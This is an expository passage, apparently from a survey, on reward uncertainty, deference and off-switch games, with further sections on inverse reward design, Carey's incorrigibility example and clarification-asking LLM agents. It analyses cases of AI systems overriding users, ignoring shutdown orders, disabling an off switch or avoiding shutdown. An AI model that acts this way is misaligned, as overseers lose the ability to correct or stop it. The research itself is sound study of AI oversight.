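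where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the true reward. If the training environment has no lava, the designer's choice provides no evidence about lava. True rewards that penalize lava, ignore it or favour it all remain possible.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target while avoiding grass. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 measurements for each square, and the designer, who had forgotten about lava, valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2.

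Robots that treated the stated reward as evidence and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The cautious robots sampled rewards from their belief and planned for the worst of them, so the main comparison changed both the belief and the planning rule. The paper's appendix notes that changing the belief alone would not have made the robots cautious, because a planner that maximizes expected reward uses only the average reward under its belief.

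In a constructed example, crossing a patch of unfamiliar terrain saves 2 units of travel. The stated reward gives the terrain a value of 0, but a robot with a wide belief assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and 10.

| Belief about the terrain | Planning rule | Value of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0 | Expected reward | 2 | Cross |
| Certainly 0 | Worst case | 2 | Cross |
| −10, 0 or 10 | Expected reward | 2 | Cross |
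| −10, 0 or 10 | Worst case | −8 | Go around |

The robot avoids the terrain only if it has both the wide belief and the cautious rule. This caution is indiscriminate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The robot's behaviour also depends on what counts as zero reward. If the zero point is its starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero point at the average features of the training behaviour, which makes the robot favour familiar terrain.

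If the robot can ask the designer about the terrain, the wide belief matters even without a cautious rule. Crossing is worth −8, 2 or 12, and a robot that knew the answer would cross only in the last two cases. This raises the average value from 2 to 4.67, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would ask if doing so reduced its reward by less than 2.67. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be key to dealing with badly specified goals.

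### Overseers who make mistakes or know less

The case for deferring weakens quickly if the overseer can be wrong. In Neth's version of the hotel example, the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking immediately is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she prefers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The assistant therefore books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2 percent.

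Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. If the error rate is 2 percent, the assistant loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel even if she refused. This is because, after a refusal, there is still a 16 percent chance that she wants the booking, in which case it is worth 45 to her on average, and an 84 percent chance that she doesn't and would lose only 5.

In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an overseer who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the act. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

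σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the act. The robot has more reason to defer when its uncertainty is wider or the person is more responsive, and more reason to rely on its own judgement when |μ| is large. If μ and σ are both 1, deferring to a rational person gains 0.08 compared with acting, but deferring to a person with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U)) loses about an eighth of a unit.

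Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a system with a badly chosen prior could dismiss an adult's objection as it would a toddler's. Neth points out that making a system uncertain about people's preferences was supposed to spare designers from specifying those preferences correctly. If people can give misleading answers, designers have to get the prior right instead.

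Keeping a set of beliefs can also reduce a system's incentive to ask, as with the assistant that would accept a loss to avoid seeing a phone's colour scheme. Neth notes that agents especially concerned about bad outcomes sometimes avoid information too.

Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack information that the system has. In one example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

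| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only with the other kind of code. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that full communication always makes deferring optimal, but that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

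### A broad belief in the wrong model

A system can be very uncertain and still be wrong about which possibilities exist. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's values. The robot considers the two kinds of values equally likely. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, in which case the robot thinks the risky act is worth either 2 or 54.

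A robot with this error takes the risky act whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down, because the act seems better under both kinds of values. The robot is as uncertain as its model allows, but no answer from the person could change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs in one case in twenty, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The highest possible gain is 2, so the average is negative however well the person gives orders.

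A shutdown command that the robot cannot override solves the problem in this example. The person can order the safe act and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the command works. Carey therefore wants a small, carefully verified shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove.

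Broader models do help with some errors. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated robots that learned a person's values from orders. Robots whose models left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still outperformed robots that always obeyed. This favours including many possible human concerns in the model, whatever probabilities the system then assigns to them.

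Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them, and if the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replies that a robot could pass such a test and still be dangerous. For example, it might treat a good act and a bad one as the same, predict the person's orders perfectly and always carry out the bad one.

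### Deference fades as the system learns

In the off-switch game, the gain from deferring shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U. Any drawback to asking, or any chance that the person will make a mistake, can then outweigh that gain. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot gradually obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It also earned more than a robot that always obeyed, because it stopped carrying out mistaken orders.

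This is good if the robot has learned the right values. Critics argue that people need an off switch because the learning might go wrong, and that a system that expects to become certain later may have a reason to avoid being shut down now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Defenders can fairly reply that any method that acts on learned values has to learn them correctly, but this means that uncertainty can't replace a correct method of learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how hard it is to find such a method that uses behaviour alone.

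A designer could keep a system deferring by making its beliefs more uncertain than the evidence supports. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, because the robot was worse at choosing which act to propose. Usefulness fell further when the robot had more acts to choose from.

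### Assistants that ask clarifying questions

Some recent assistants based on language models choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the system's belief. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this measure to train a model to ask questions when a request leaves out details that a software tool needs.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one closer to the off-switch calculation. Its system, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement in the final response outweighs the burden on the user.

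The first tests of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, entropy-based methods were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, users could also correct bad answers. Only REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it took into account that acting could also reveal what the user wanted. These results fit Regan and Boutilier's earlier finding that the questions that best reduce regret may leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

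In a second test, the assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. With no examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 percent of new users' preferences. It did about as well as always asking, with roughly one eleventh as many questions. With examples from other users, it satisfied 56.0 percent, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, which asked about five times as many questions. The improvement with examples supports the view that a system should begin with knowledge about people, since the examples gave it a better idea of what a new user might want.

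Both tests used simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question may be valuable mainly because its answer allows a better question later.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

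A system that asks often can still be poor at judging when to ask. The assistant in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases, including clear instructions. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but were much less accurate across all cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions in software tasks can waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

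Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. They suggest that the models used the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider whether to ask.

The stakes should also affect whether a system asks, because doubling the importance of every possible outcome doubles the gain from asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests of five widely used coding agent configurations on 69 families of computer administration tasks, with instructions that varied in clarity. Cues about how much damage an action could cause had only a weak effect on what the agents did.
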